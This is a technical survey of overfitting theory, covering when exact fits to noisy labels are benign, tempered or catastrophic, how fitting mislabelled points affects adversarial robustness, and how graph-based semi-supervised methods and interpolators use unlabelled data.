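Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that a neural network can overfit benignly even when training moves its weights far from their starting values, where the neural tangent kernel approximation no longer holds. Their inputs form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, and an adversary may corrupt a small constant fraction of the labels. The network has one hidden layer of any width, with smoothed leaky ReLU units, whose slope is positive everywhere. Gradient descent trains the first layer on the logistic loss, while the second layer keeps its random starting weights.

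With high probability, training fits all the labels, including the corrupted ones, and drives the loss as low as desired. The test error on similarly corrupted data is at most

(fraction of corrupted labels) + 2 exp(−n|μ|⁴/(Cp))

where p is now the input dimension and C is a constant. The second term is negligible if n|μ|⁴ is much larger than p, and no method could do much better when the corruption is random. The proof relies on the fact that random vectors in very high dimensions are almost at right angles. Each example can then be fitted with little effect on the others, and Frei and colleagues showed that the losses on all examples fall at roughly the same rate. Corrupted examples therefore never dominate the updates, and the direction that the correctly labelled examples share prevails.

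The theorem's assumptions are strong. The input dimension must exceed a constant times n² log n, which is about seven million for 1,000 examples even if the constant is 1. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, n² alone is 2.5 billion, but each image has only 3,072 dimensions. The theorem also assumes two clusters that a linear classifier could separate, so it does not cover problems that require learning something nonlinear. It is good evidence that nonlinear training does not destroy the linear mechanism, but it explains little about networks trained on photographs.

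In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), also from that year, each input has one patch with a signal and one with noise. The trained network predicts well if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. But as Frei and colleagues point out, the signal patch fully determines the label, so there are no wrong labels to fit, and the result is less relevant to noisy labels than the title suggests.

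Attention, the transformer component that sets how much weight each part of an input receives, offers another way to separate signal from noise. *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs made of several tokens, each a vector of d numbers. One token contains one of two fixed signals, and the others are random. A single attention head averages the tokens using learned weights, and a linear layer classifies the average. The researchers flipped a small fraction of the training labels.

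They proved that two steps of gradient descent are enough to fit every training label, with a test error close to the fraction of flipped labels. On correctly labelled examples, the signal token keeps a substantial share of the attention. On flipped examples, nearly all the attention goes to the random tokens, which the model can use to memorise the wrong label because no other example has them. A new input contains random tokens the model has not seen, so the memorised labels have little effect and the model usually relies on the signal.

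The signal must be strong enough for this to work. Magen and colleagues measure its strength by the length of the signal token divided by the typical length of a random one, and require this ratio to be at least of order 1/√n. They also prove that below this level the minimum-norm solution fits the training data but predicts poorly, so the requirement is not just a convenience of the proof. Other assumptions are more restrictive. The dimension must again exceed a multiple of n² log n, the number of tokens must stay fixed as n grows, and the result for two steps allows the step size to vary by only 2%. In their experiments, smaller steps also worked but took longer to fit the flipped labels.

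*Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) analyses a two-layer transformer trained with flipped labels, without assuming, as Magen and colleagues do, that the random tokens are at right angles to the signals. It also finds that overfitting is benign or harmful depending on the ratio of signal to noise. In the benign case the model learns the signal early in training and then converges, whereas in the harmful case it learns the noise first and training diverges.

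## From 2022: When fitting noisy labels costs accuracy or robustness

Most proofs of benign overfitting apply to inputs with far more dimensions than there are training examples. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) kept the task fixed and studied the test error as the number of examples grows. They found that many models that fit their training data exactly suffer a loss of accuracy that never disappears but stays bounded. They called this tempered overfitting, a middle case between benign and catastrophic.

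| Type | Test error in regression | Test error in classification | Feature variances in kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | σ², the lowest achievable | The lowest achievable | 1/(i (ln i)^α) with α > 1, or any variances with a fixed ridge penalty |
| Tempered | Finite but above σ² | Between the lowest achievable and chance | 1/i^α with α > 1 |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | Chance | 1/i^(ln i), or a faster decay |

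The last column treats kernel regression as linear regression on an infinite list of features, where the i-th feature has variance vᵢ. Bartlett and colleagues had already identified the benign case without a penalty. For the others, Mallinar and colleagues used a formula from statistical physics. It gives each feature a score Lᵢ = vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ), between 0 and 1, for how well the model learns that feature, with κ chosen so that the scores add up to n. With many examples, the test error is then about

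σ² n/(n − sum of the Lᵢ²)

The test error is very large when the model learns roughly n features fully and the rest hardly at all, because the sum of the squared scores is then close to n. Small scores spread over many features keep the sum far below n, so noise in the labels adds little to the error. When the variances are 1/i^α, the sum is (1 − 1/α)n, so the test error settles at ασ².

For data on a d-dimensional surface, the Laplace kernel has α = 1 + 1/d, which gives an excess error of σ²/d, or 0.1σ² when d = 10. The neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network has the same α on a sphere. The Gaussian kernel's variances fall faster than any power, so its exact fits are catastrophic.

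The formula treats the features as Gaussian, which is only an approximation. In one dimension, the Laplace kernel ends up joining neighbouring points with straight lines. The average excess error from noise along such a line is 2σ²/3, while the formula gives σ². The formula therefore gives the right type of overfitting here but the wrong constant.

The simplest tempered method is one-nearest-neighbour, which copies the label of the closest training example. With enough data, that example is almost identical to the new input, but its label is still noisy, so the excess error in regression settles at the noise variance, σ². In a two-class problem with a fraction q of labels flipped, the method gives the wrong class with probability q, however much data it has. Averaging over k neighbours, with k growing like log n, removes this extra error but no longer fits every label.

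### Where trained networks fall

Mallinar and colleagues trained image networks to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles, flipped a chosen share of the training labels, and measured the error on correctly labelled test images. As the training set grew, this error settled at a level that was roughly one percentage point higher for each extra per cent of labels flipped, much as it does for one-nearest-neighbour. Under benign overfitting, it would have approached zero. When a few training labels were wrong, a three-layer network could not learn even that the correct answer was always 1.

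Early stopping greatly reduced test error. On photographs of the house-number digits 0 and 1, networks stopped at the best moment came close to zero error as the data grew, even when many labels were flipped. When the same networks were trained to an exact fit, their overfitting was tempered, meaning that test error levelled off above the lowest achievable. In a regression task, test error came close to the lowest achievable early in training, then began to rise once training error fell below the noise level.

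These experiments are good evidence that standard networks do not overfit benignly when many labels are wrong, although the datasets were of moderate size. The three types describe what happens as the training set grows without limit, and a given dataset may be far from that limit. This may be why the Gaussian kernel machines of 2018 coped well with noisy MNIST labels. In simulations by Mallinar and colleagues, the more dimensions the inputs had, the larger the training set had to be before the Gaussian kernel's error began to diverge. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) still uses the three-way division and classes the peak of double descent as catastrophic.

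### Why a fixed input dimension is a problem

In high dimensions, a new input is usually far from every training example, so fitting the noisy label of one example barely changes the prediction for that input. If the dimension stays fixed as the number of training examples grows, the examples fill the space, and every new input has close neighbours with noisy labels.

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, studied the minimum-norm interpolator for a Laplace kernel exp(−c × distance), where a larger c makes the kernel narrower. They proved that in any fixed odd dimension, fitting noisy labels exactly keeps the excess error above a positive constant as n grows, even if someone chooses c after seeing the data. They expected the same in even dimensions, where the proof needs harder tools.

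The proof divides the possible widths into two ranges. Most training examples are about n^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbour.

- If the kernel is at least about that wide, the fitted function cannot change much over a shorter distance. It is wrong at a noisy example and so also wrong throughout a surrounding region with volume of order 1/n. There are n such regions, so their total volume does not shrink as n grows.
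- If the kernel is much narrower, the fitted function drops towards zero between the examples and misses most of the signal.

The ranges overlap, so no width escapes both problems.

Stopping slightly short of an exact fit does not help. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved that the excess error stays above a positive constant whenever the training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction and the function's norm is at most a constant times that of the minimum-norm interpolator. Kernel regression meets the norm condition at every stage of gradient descent and with any ridge penalty. They derived a similar result for the neural tangent kernels of ReLU networks that also applies to extremely wide networks that behave like those kernels.

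Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, removed the need for a kernel. A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function and of its derivatives up to some order k, by integrating their p-th powers. Karhadkar and colleagues considered every exact fit whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible, and proved that with enough data the excess error is at least

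C γ^(−pd/(kp − d))

where C does not depend on the number of examples. They first build an exact fit from separate bumps, one per example, which limits how large the smallest norm can be. They then show that many noisy examples are well separated from the others, and that a function within the norm limit cannot recover from its error at such an example without being wrong in a sizeable region around it.

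The bound weakens quickly as γ grows. With three-dimensional inputs, second derivatives and p = 2, the exponent is −6, so doubling the permitted norm divides the guaranteed error by 64. The theorem also requires k to lie between d/p and 1.5d/p, which excludes smoother functions. For certain kernels on a sphere, Haas and colleagues proved a version without an upper limit on smoothness.

The effect of overfitting in shallow ReLU networks depends on the dimension and the error measure. According to Karhadkar and colleagues, Kornowski and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer networks trained on a constant answer with some labels flipped. Overfitting was benign when the dimension exceeded about n² log n, but only tempered in one dimension. Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer networks that fit noisy one-dimensional data with the smallest norm. They found that overfitting was tempered for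 absolute error but catastrophic for squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes.

### A smooth function with narrow spikes

All these lower bounds assume that the fitted function is not much rougher than it needs to be. Haas and colleagues showed that without this restriction, an exact fit can be benign in any dimension. They add two kernels together:

k(x, x′) = smooth kernel + ρ × very narrow kernel

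The narrow kernel is 1 when x and x′ are the same point and almost zero for any two different training examples. In the equations for the fit, it therefore adds ρ to each example's similarity with itself, just as a ridge penalty of ρ would. The smooth part of the solution is almost exactly the ridge regression fit. The narrow part adds a spike at each example that makes up the difference between the smooth part and the label, then returns to zero. The many weak directions in high-dimensional linear regression have the same effect.

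The spikes must be narrower than about n^(−2/d), roughly the distance between the closest two of n random points. For 10,000 examples in a unit square, typical neighbours are about 0.01 apart, but a spike can be at most about 0.0001 wide. Together, the spikes cover about one ten-thousandth of the square, so a new input almost never lands on one. The weight ρ must also shrink as the data grow, but slowly enough that nρ⁴ goes to infinity. With a good choice of ρ, the error falls at the best possible rate, apart from a factor of log² n.

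A model therefore needs to have very large derivatives at the training points and be smooth everywhere else. A flat function with spikes, which some graph methods for unlabelled data produce, would miss the signal. Choosing ρ is the same problem as choosing a ridge penalty, so this method still needs regularisation but moves it into the kernel. Fitting the labels exactly does not improve accuracy, since the smooth part alone would predict equally well.

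Haas and colleagues made a network behave this way by changing its activation function from ReLU(x) to approximately

ReLU(x) + 0.014 sin(100x + π/4)

Haas and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points from a circle. The ordinary ReLU network fitted the points too smoothly and predicted badly. The modified network, which had a sine term added to its activation function, also fitted every point but came close to the lowest achievable error. Removing the sine term after training left a smooth curve close to the true one. Sine terms with other amplitudes and frequencies worked less well, and they did not know how to design such activation functions for more complex networks. The experiment shows that benign interpolation is possible in low dimensions, but standard ReLU networks do not seem to achieve it without modification.

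### Wrong predictions near mislabelled points

A narrow spike hardly affects the average test error, but someone looking for mistakes can find it. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. The adversarial error is the share of inputs that have a misclassified point within a given distance.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that fitting wrong labels can make this error large for any type of classifier. Suppose the inputs form 100 equally common clusters of radius r, each containing a single class, and a random 1% of training labels are wrong. With about 76,000 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled example. A model that fits the data exactly is wrong at that example, which lies within 2r of everything else in the cluster, so every input has a wrongly classified point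 within 2r even if the ordinary test error is zero. More data makes this worse by adding more mislabelled points. In a model with continuous scores, the prediction is also wrong in a small region around each of these points.

The linear example with ten strong and 100,000 weak directions has the same weakness. Fitting the noise changed an ordinary prediction by only about 0.1σ, but the weights that absorb the noise have a combined length of about 3.2σ. Moving the input a distance of 1 in the direction of these weights, about a tenth of the input's length, therefore changes the prediction by 3.2σ. The squared length of the weights is roughly nσ²/T, where T is the total variance of the weak directions. Benign overfitting requires T to be much smaller than n, so the condition that preserves the signal also makes the fit sensitive to an adversary. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting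 for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that fitting noise makes the adversarial error very large even when the true model is robust.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on 4,000 noisy copies of two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They flipped some of the labels, trained a four-layer network and attacked it by changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. When the copies differed little from each other, the network could not memorise the wrong labels, and both the test error and the adversarial error stayed low. When the copies differed more, it fitted every label. At the highest variance tested, the adversarial error jumped at some levels of label noise while the test error stayed near zero. In the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples. There were far fewer adversarial examples early in training, when the network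 had learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones.

On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error also rose much faster with label noise than ordinary test error did. But Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised label noise alone can explain.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict this, but it shows only that the minimum-norm interpolator is robust to some alterations of the inputs, not necessarily to ones large enough to matter. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst alterations of each training input within a chosen radius. The paper proves that such training produces exactly the minimum-norm interpolator when the radius is below a threshold. That threshold can be small. In the linear example, with equal signal and noise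 variance, it is about 0.1, or 1% of the length of an input.

Adversarial training with a larger radius leaves some wrong labels unfitted. When Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the MNIST labels, ordinary training fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels. About 9,000 images had randomised labels, and roughly 8,100 of those labels were wrong, so the network still fitted most of the wrong ones.

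Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A ResNet-50 network reached 95.25% test accuracy with ordinary training, 92.77% with adversarial training at a small perturbation radius and 81.62% at a larger one. Robust self-training, which adds unlabelled inputs, is meant to reduce this loss. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the loss to unusual but correctly labelled training images, which the robust networks failed to fit. They found pairs of nearly identical training and test images that a robust network got wrong and an ordinary one got right.

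### When a close fit is necessary

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, had already explained why ignoring unusual examples can reduce accuracy. He models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as the species within the class "bird". Many are rare, and a training set of n examples may contain only one example of a species. If that species accounts for about 1/n of all cases, learning its label lowers the error rate by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, learning its label makes almost no difference. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish these two situations from a single example, so it has to fit both kinds of example to get the lower error rate.

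Feldman proved that the expected error exceeds the lowest achievable by at least

τ × (number of unfitted examples that are the only one of their kind)

where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. He works this out for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ is 0.47/n. With ten balanced classes, a learner that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable, which is about 15%.

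The argument requires several conditions:

- A substantial share of cases must come from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. If the rare ones are all much rarer than that, not fitting them costs almost nothing.
- The learner must be unable to work out the label from the other examples.
- Fitting an example must improve predictions for the rest of its subpopulation.
- If some labels are wrong, the observed label must still be the most likely one. The cost of not fitting it shrinks as the lead over the next most likely label narrows.

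Noisy labels are therefore worth fitting only when there is no better evidence of the correct label. If a mislabelled cat image is one of hundreds of similar cat images, a model can learn the correct label from the others, and fitting the wrong one can do harm.

In later experiments, Feldman and Zhang found many memorised examples in standard image datasets, and removing them from the training set significantly lowered test accuracy. Feldman also cites training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example. Models trained this way reached test accuracy of 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on the house-number digits, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without privacy. Private training also adds random noise, which may explain part of the difference. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports supporting evidence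 from text, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

Accurate prediction can require a close fit to the training data even without rare subpopulations. In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) studied linear regression with more weights than examples, a low noise variance σ², and inputs whose variance does not differ too much between directions. They proved that the best predictor has a training error of order σ⁴, far below σ². Once training error passes a threshold of that order, test error rises at least in proportion to training error.

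Suppose there are twice as many weights as examples, the signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.01. The best predictor is then a ridge fit with a training error of about 0.0002, or 2% of the noise variance. An exact fit has a test error about 0.0004 higher than the ridge fit. Solving their equations for the best predictor with a training error of 0.01, equal to the noise variance, gives a test error only about 0.002 higher than the ridge fit. All three predictors miss about half of the signal, because the training inputs span only half of the directions. The result shows that stopping at the noise level is not optimal, but not that it raises test error by much.

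The condition on the variances is essential. In the noise-free problem of Ranade and Sahai, one direction has much more variance than each of the others, and a good linear combination of the training examples may have to fit them badly. With 50,000 ordinary directions and one that has 100 times the variance of each, an exact fit needs 500 examples to reduce the test error to about a quarter of the error from always predicting zero, while the best linear combination needs about 15. With only 15 or so examples, an exact fit gives too little weight to the informative direction, and correcting this makes the predictions overshoot the training labels. Ranade and Sahai also show that combining the examples nonlinearly can avoid the large training error.

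## From 2003: Spreading a few labels over many unlabelled points

Oymak and Gulcu ask how much regularisation matters once a model also learns from unlabelled data. The question came up earlier in work on graph methods, which fit a few labels exactly and use many unlabelled points to choose among the exact fits.

Semi-supervised methods can make the cluster assumption, which is that points in the same cluster tend to share a class. They can also assume smoothness, meaning that labels change slowly where inputs are dense. A third possible assumption is that inputs lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, so points close together along the surface should share a label.

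### When unlabelled inputs help

*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) exam
ines what happens without any such assumption. It gives the semi-supervised learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution, as if it had infinitely many unlabelled examples. The learner must find a threshold on a line, with one class to its left and the other to its right. The labelled examples leave a gap in which the threshold must lie, and a learner that knows the distribution can place its threshold so that half of the gap's probability falls on each side. This at most roughly halves the number of labels needed. For an error below 1% with 95% confidence, the paper's formulas give about 300 labelled examples without knowledge of the distribution and about 185 with it.

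The shape of the distribution does not help further. Stretching parts of the line can make any smooth distribution uniform while keeping every threshold a threshold. A dip in the density is therefore evidence of a class boundary only if we already assume that boundaries run through dips. With noisy labels, Ben-David and colleagues again found a gain of at most a constant factor. They conjectured the same for other kinds of classifier, although *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (2013) reports a result that suggests otherwise. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (2016) calls semi-supervised learning without assumptions "an impossible endeavour", but this concerns the worst case, in which some distribution always exists where unlabelled data bring no advantage. That distribution need not resemble real data.

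A learner can still go wrong when each class forms a single cluster. Ben-David and colleagues took two bell curves of equal width, one for each class, with centres two standard deviations apart. The best boundary is midway between the centres, but inputs are densest there, so a method that puts the boundary in a sparse region misplaces it. In another example, with unequal widths and centres further apart, a boundary through the sparsest point makes about a quarter more errors than the best one.

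Unlabelled data can make a large difference when the link between inputs and labels is strong. *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning* (Niyogi, 2013) describes problems that no supervised learner can learn effectively. A learner that knows the manifold, or estimates it from unlabelled inputs, can learn them from relatively few labels.

Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, worked out how much an unlabelled example is worth when each class is a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. Let s be the distance from each cloud's centre to the midpoint between them, in standard deviations, with s at most 1. If there are n labelled and m unlabelled examples, and enough of them to beat guessing, the lowest achievable excess error is of the order of

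e^(−s²/2) × d / (s(n + s²m))

An unlabelled example is therefore worth about s² labelled ones. With s = 0.5, 2,000 unlabelled examples count as 500 labelled ones, and adding 100 labelled examples brings the total to 600. A simpler method finds the boundary from the unlabelled inputs alone and uses the labels only to decide which side is which, so it gains the equivalent of 500 labelled examples rather than 600. Another simple method uses only the labelled examples. Since the sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger, making full use of both kinds of data can improve on the better of these two methods only by a constant factor.

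That factor can still be useful. On ten real two-class tasks, Țifrea and colleagues found that self-training with a ridge penalty could outperform both simple methods, as could a weighted average of those two methods. Jingge Zhu (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, proved a related result for models in which the same parameters govern inputs and labels. Under certain conditions, excess error shrinks as 1/n² with n labelled examples and about n² unlabelled ones, compared with 1/n with the labelled examples alone.

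### A graph that holds the labels fixed

In 2003, Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, turned the smoothness assumption into an algorithm. Every input, labelled or not, is a node in a graph. The edge between nodes i and j has a weight such as wᵢⱼ = exp(−distance²/σ²), so only near neighbours have strong edges. The algorithm holds each labelled node at its label, 0 or 1, and chooses the values f of the other nodes to minimise

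E(f) = ½ × sum over all i and j of wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

At the minimum, each unlabelled node's value is the weighted average of its neighbours' values. Nodes with values above ½ go to class 1.

Suppose two unlabelled points lie in a row between a point labelled 0 and a point labelled 1. If all three edges have equal weight, the method gives the unlabelled points the values 1/3 and 2/3. If the middle edge has a tenth of the weight of the others, because there is a gap in the data, the values are 1/12 and 11/12, so most of the change happens across the gap, as the cluster assumption requires. Zhu and colleagues also tried the method on points arranged in two spirals, with two labels and 184 unlabelled points. The predicted labels followed the spirals, whereas those from simple nearest-neighbour methods would not.

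This method fits the labelled data exactly. It has one free value for every unlabelled point, so infinitely many solutions match the labels, and minimising E gives the smoothest of them. The minimum-norm interpolator is also the exact fit with the smallest penalty, but its penalty doesn't depend on the data, whereas E depends on the unlabelled points. Zhu and colleagues justified the exact fit by assuming that the labels contain no noise. For doubtful labels, they suggested attaching an extra node to each labelled point and moving the label there, so that the fitted value at the point can differ from the label.

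They also noticed that on real data the cut-off at ½ tended to put far too many points in one class. They attributed this to a poorly estimated graph and rescaled the values to match the expected class proportions, which in effect moves the cut-off.

Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, used two penalties. Their objective has the form

average loss on labelled examples + a × (kernel norm of f)² + b × E(f)

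The kernel norm measures how rough f is across the whole input space, while E measures how much f varies along the data. The labels enter through a loss, so f need not match them exactly. If b is zero, the method is an ordinary support vector machine or regularised least squares, depending on the loss. The function f also gives predictions for new inputs, whereas the 2003 method gives values only for points already in the graph.

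### Almost flat, with spikes at the labels

More unlabelled points give a more detailed picture of the input distribution, but they don't always help the 2003 method. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, kept the number of labels fixed and let the number of unlabelled points grow without limit. In two or more dimensions, the solution becomes almost constant, with a narrow spike at each labelled point. It still matches every label, but the labels hardly affect the values anywhere else.

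As the points fill the space and the edges get shorter, a rescaled version of E approaches the integral of |∇f|²ρ², where ∇f is the slope of f and ρ is the density of the inputs. A spike is steep but occupies very little space. The table gives this integral for a bump of height 1 around a labelled point when the density is 1. For the cones, r is the radius of the base, and for the logarithmic bump, which ends at distance 1, it is the radius of the flat top.

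| Bump | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone, one dimension | 20 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Cone, two dimensions | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Logarithmic bump, two dimensions | 2.73 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| Cone, three dimensions | 0.42 | 0.042 | 0.00042 |

A cone has slope 1/r and a base with volume proportional to r^d, so its penalty is proportional to r^(d−2). In one dimension, narrow spikes have a large penalty, so the method works well. Its predictions follow straight lines between the labels where the data are evenly spread, and change more quickly where the data are sparse. In three dimensions, narrow cones have almost no penalty.

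Two dimensions is the borderline case, where a cone costs the same at any width and a cheap spike needs a different shape. Nadler and colleagues used a logarithmic one. A simple version equals 1 up to distance r from the labelled point, ln(R/t)/ln(R/r) at a distance t between r and R, and 0 beyond R. Its squared slope at distance t is 1/(t ln(R/r))², and a ring at that distance has circumference 2πt. Adding up the rings gives

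integral from r to R of 2πt/(t ln(R/r))² dt = 2π/ln(R/r)

This tends to zero as r shrinks, but slowly. With R = 1, reducing r from 0.01 to 0.0001 only halves the cost.

The value at a node is also the probability that a random walk starting there reaches a label of 1 before a label of 0. When labels are very rare, the walk wanders over the whole graph before reaching one, so the probability hardly depends on the starting point. Every unlabelled value is then close to the same weighted average of the labels, and a cut-off at ½ can put nearly all the points in one class. This may partly explain the imbalance that Zhu and colleagues saw.

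Nadler and colleagues drew 3,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in the plane and labelled two points in each, as +1 or −1. The fitted values were almost constant, and a cut-off at zero misclassified 45% of the points. A well-chosen cut-off still gave sensible classes, so the small differences between values contained useful information. They then tried 20 dimensions with one label per class. As they added unlabelled points, the squared error approached that of a constant prediction, even though they chose σ using the test error, but the classification error with the best cut-off fell slightly. Nearly constant fitted values are therefore unsuitable for regression or for measuring confidence, but they can still be used for classification if the class proportions are known well enough to set the cut-off.

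Changing the strength of the penalty does not solve the problem. Even if a squared loss on the labels replaces the exact constraint, a spiky function makes the loss zero and E nearly zero, whatever the weight on E. Keeping the width σ fixed as points accumulate is worse, because the solution then degenerates even in one dimension.

Haas and colleagues' benign interpolators also have narrow spikes at the training points, but those spikes fit only the noise, while a smooth function fits the signal. The graph method penalises spikes less than any smooth function that fits the signal, so its spikes fit both the signal and the noise.

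### Stronger penalties and more labels

The cone calculation suggests one remedy. If E uses the p-th power of each difference instead of the square, a cone costs an amount proportional to r^(d−p), which grows as r shrinks if p exceeds d. Flores Rios, Calder and Lerman (2019), in *Algorithms for ℓp-Based Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs*, credit El Alaoui and colleagues with proposing this penalty for problems with few labels. They also cite a proof that, with a fixed number of labels, it degenerates when p is at most d and can work when p is above d. The underlying reason is Morrey's inequality:

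|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C × (integral of |∇f|^p)^(1/p) × |x − y|^(1 − d/p)

When p exceeds d, the last factor goes to zero as x approaches y, so a function with a limited penalty cannot jump at a labelled point.

A large p does not prevent spikes if the edges are too long. Suppose the graph has n points in d dimensions and joins those closer than ε. With the usual scaling, the penalty for a spike at a single node is about 1/(nε^p). For this penalty to be large, ε must be well below n^(−1/p), but it must be above about (ln n/n)^(1/d) to keep the graph connected. Both conditions can hold for large n only if p exceeds d. With 100,000 points in a unit square and p = 4, the range for ε is roughly 0.01 to 0.06, ignoring constants. Calder (2017), in *Consistency of Lipschitz Learning with Infinite Unlabeled Data and Finite Labeled Data*, attributes the upper limit to Slepčev and Thorpe.

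But when p is very large, the penalty barely depends on the data's density ρ. The limiting penalty is the integral of ρ²|∇f|^p, so density enters its p-th root only through ρ^(2/p), which approaches 1 as p grows. Calder proved that in the extreme case, which minimises the steepest change along any edge, the solution is well behaved with very few labels. On standard graphs, however, that solution no longer depends on how the unlabelled points are distributed, so the method is in effect supervised. Giving edges more weight in dense regions restores the dependence. Flores Rios and colleagues showed that graphs joining each point to its nearest neighbours also retain it.

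Another remedy is to penalise higher derivatives. E(f) equals f·Lf, where L is a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Replacing L with its power Lˢ penalises sharp spikes more heavily. When the number of labels is fixed, s must exceed d/2, according to *Large Data and Zero Noise Limits of Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Dunlop, Slepčev and colleagues, 2018) and *Consistency of Fractional Graph-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning with Finite Labels* (Weihs and Thorpe, 2023). The original method has s = 1, which is enough only in one dimension, while s = 2 is enough in two or three. The power can be fractional, but the graph must again not be too densely connected.

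Two older methods avoid spikes in other ways. Manifold regularisation penalises the kernel norm, which is large for a narrow spike when the kernel is smooth, so a fixed positive weight on that norm should prevent the degeneracy. Belkin and Niyogi had also proposed allowing only combinations of the first few eigenvectors of L, which are the smoothest patterns on the graph. Nadler and colleagues note that this approach remains well behaved with unlimited unlabelled data. They think it succeeds mainly when sparse regions separate the classes, because the first eigenvectors are then nearly constant within each cluster.

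The original penalty also works if there are enough labels. In *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*, Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020) let the labelled share β shrink as the graph grows. With edges of length ε, a function with single-node spikes at all βn labels has a penalty of about β/ε², while a smooth function's penalty stays roughly constant. They proved that the solution degenerates when β is well below ε². When β is well above ε², and the graph has enough points within each edge length, the solution approaches the intended smooth one with an error of about ε/√β, ignoring logarithmic factors. A random walk with steps of length ε also travels roughly this far before it reaches a label, since that takes about 1/β steps.

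With 100,000 points and ε = 0.02, the threshold is about 40 labels, up to a constant factor. In a simulation with the same number of points in a square, Calder and colleagues still saw spikes at 1,000 labels, although the rest of the solution was no longer flat.

The requirement is much harder to meet in high dimensions, where keeping the graph connected requires longer edges. For 100,000 points in a ten-dimensional unit cube, ε must be about 0.4, so the threshold is about 16% of the points, again ignoring constants. The relevant dimension is that of the surface on which the data lie, which for images may be far smaller than the number of pixels. Even so, on MNIST and two similar image datasets with very few labels, Flores Rios and colleagues found that penalties with p above 2 gave more accurate labels than the original, and that accuracy with these penalties improved as they added unlabelled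 images.

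## From 2020: Choosing an exact fit with the help of unlabelled inputs

A learner can also use unlabelled inputs to choose among the exact fits of a linear model with more weights than examples, where the effect on test error is easier to calculate than in the graph methods. With enough unlabelled inputs, the learner knows their covariance matrix S, which contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. If the inputs have mean zero, the average squared prediction on new inputs is w′Sw, and the excess error of a weight vector w is

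(w − w\*)′S(w − w\*)

where w\* is the vector of true weights and the prime turns a column of numbers into a row.

The minimum-norm interpolator, which gradient descent reaches from zero, takes no account of S. The minimum-variance interpolator makes the average squared prediction as small as an exact fit allows. If X has one training input per row and y contains the labels, the two are

minimum norm: minimise w′w subject to Xw = y, which gives X′(XX′)⁻¹y

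minimum variance: minimise w′Sw subject to Xw = y, which gives S⁻¹X′(XS⁻¹X′)⁻¹y

Suppose S is diagonal with variances 1 and 0.01, and the only training example has input (1, 0.1) and label 1. The minimum-norm weights are (0.99, 0.099) and the minimum-variance weights are (0.5, 5). A weight of 5 looks large, but the second coordinate is usually so small that it contributes little to most predictions. The excess error depends on where the label came from:

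| Source of the label | Minimum norm | Minimum variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise, true weights (0, 0) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| No noise, true weights (1, 0) | 0.0002 | 0.50 |
| No noise, true weights (0, 10) | 1.96 | 0.50 |

Knowing S therefore reduces the error from noise, but it can raise the bias. It lowers the bias only if the signal lies mainly in directions where the inputs vary little.

### Why the training inputs are not enough

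A learner could try to estimate S from the training inputs alone, but Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021) point out in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression* that the obvious estimate, X′X/n + λI, where I is the identity matrix, brings no benefit. With this estimate in place of S, the minimum-variance formula gives the minimum-norm interpolator again. Multiplying a training input by the inverse of the estimate produces another weighted sum of training inputs, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the only exact fit of that form.

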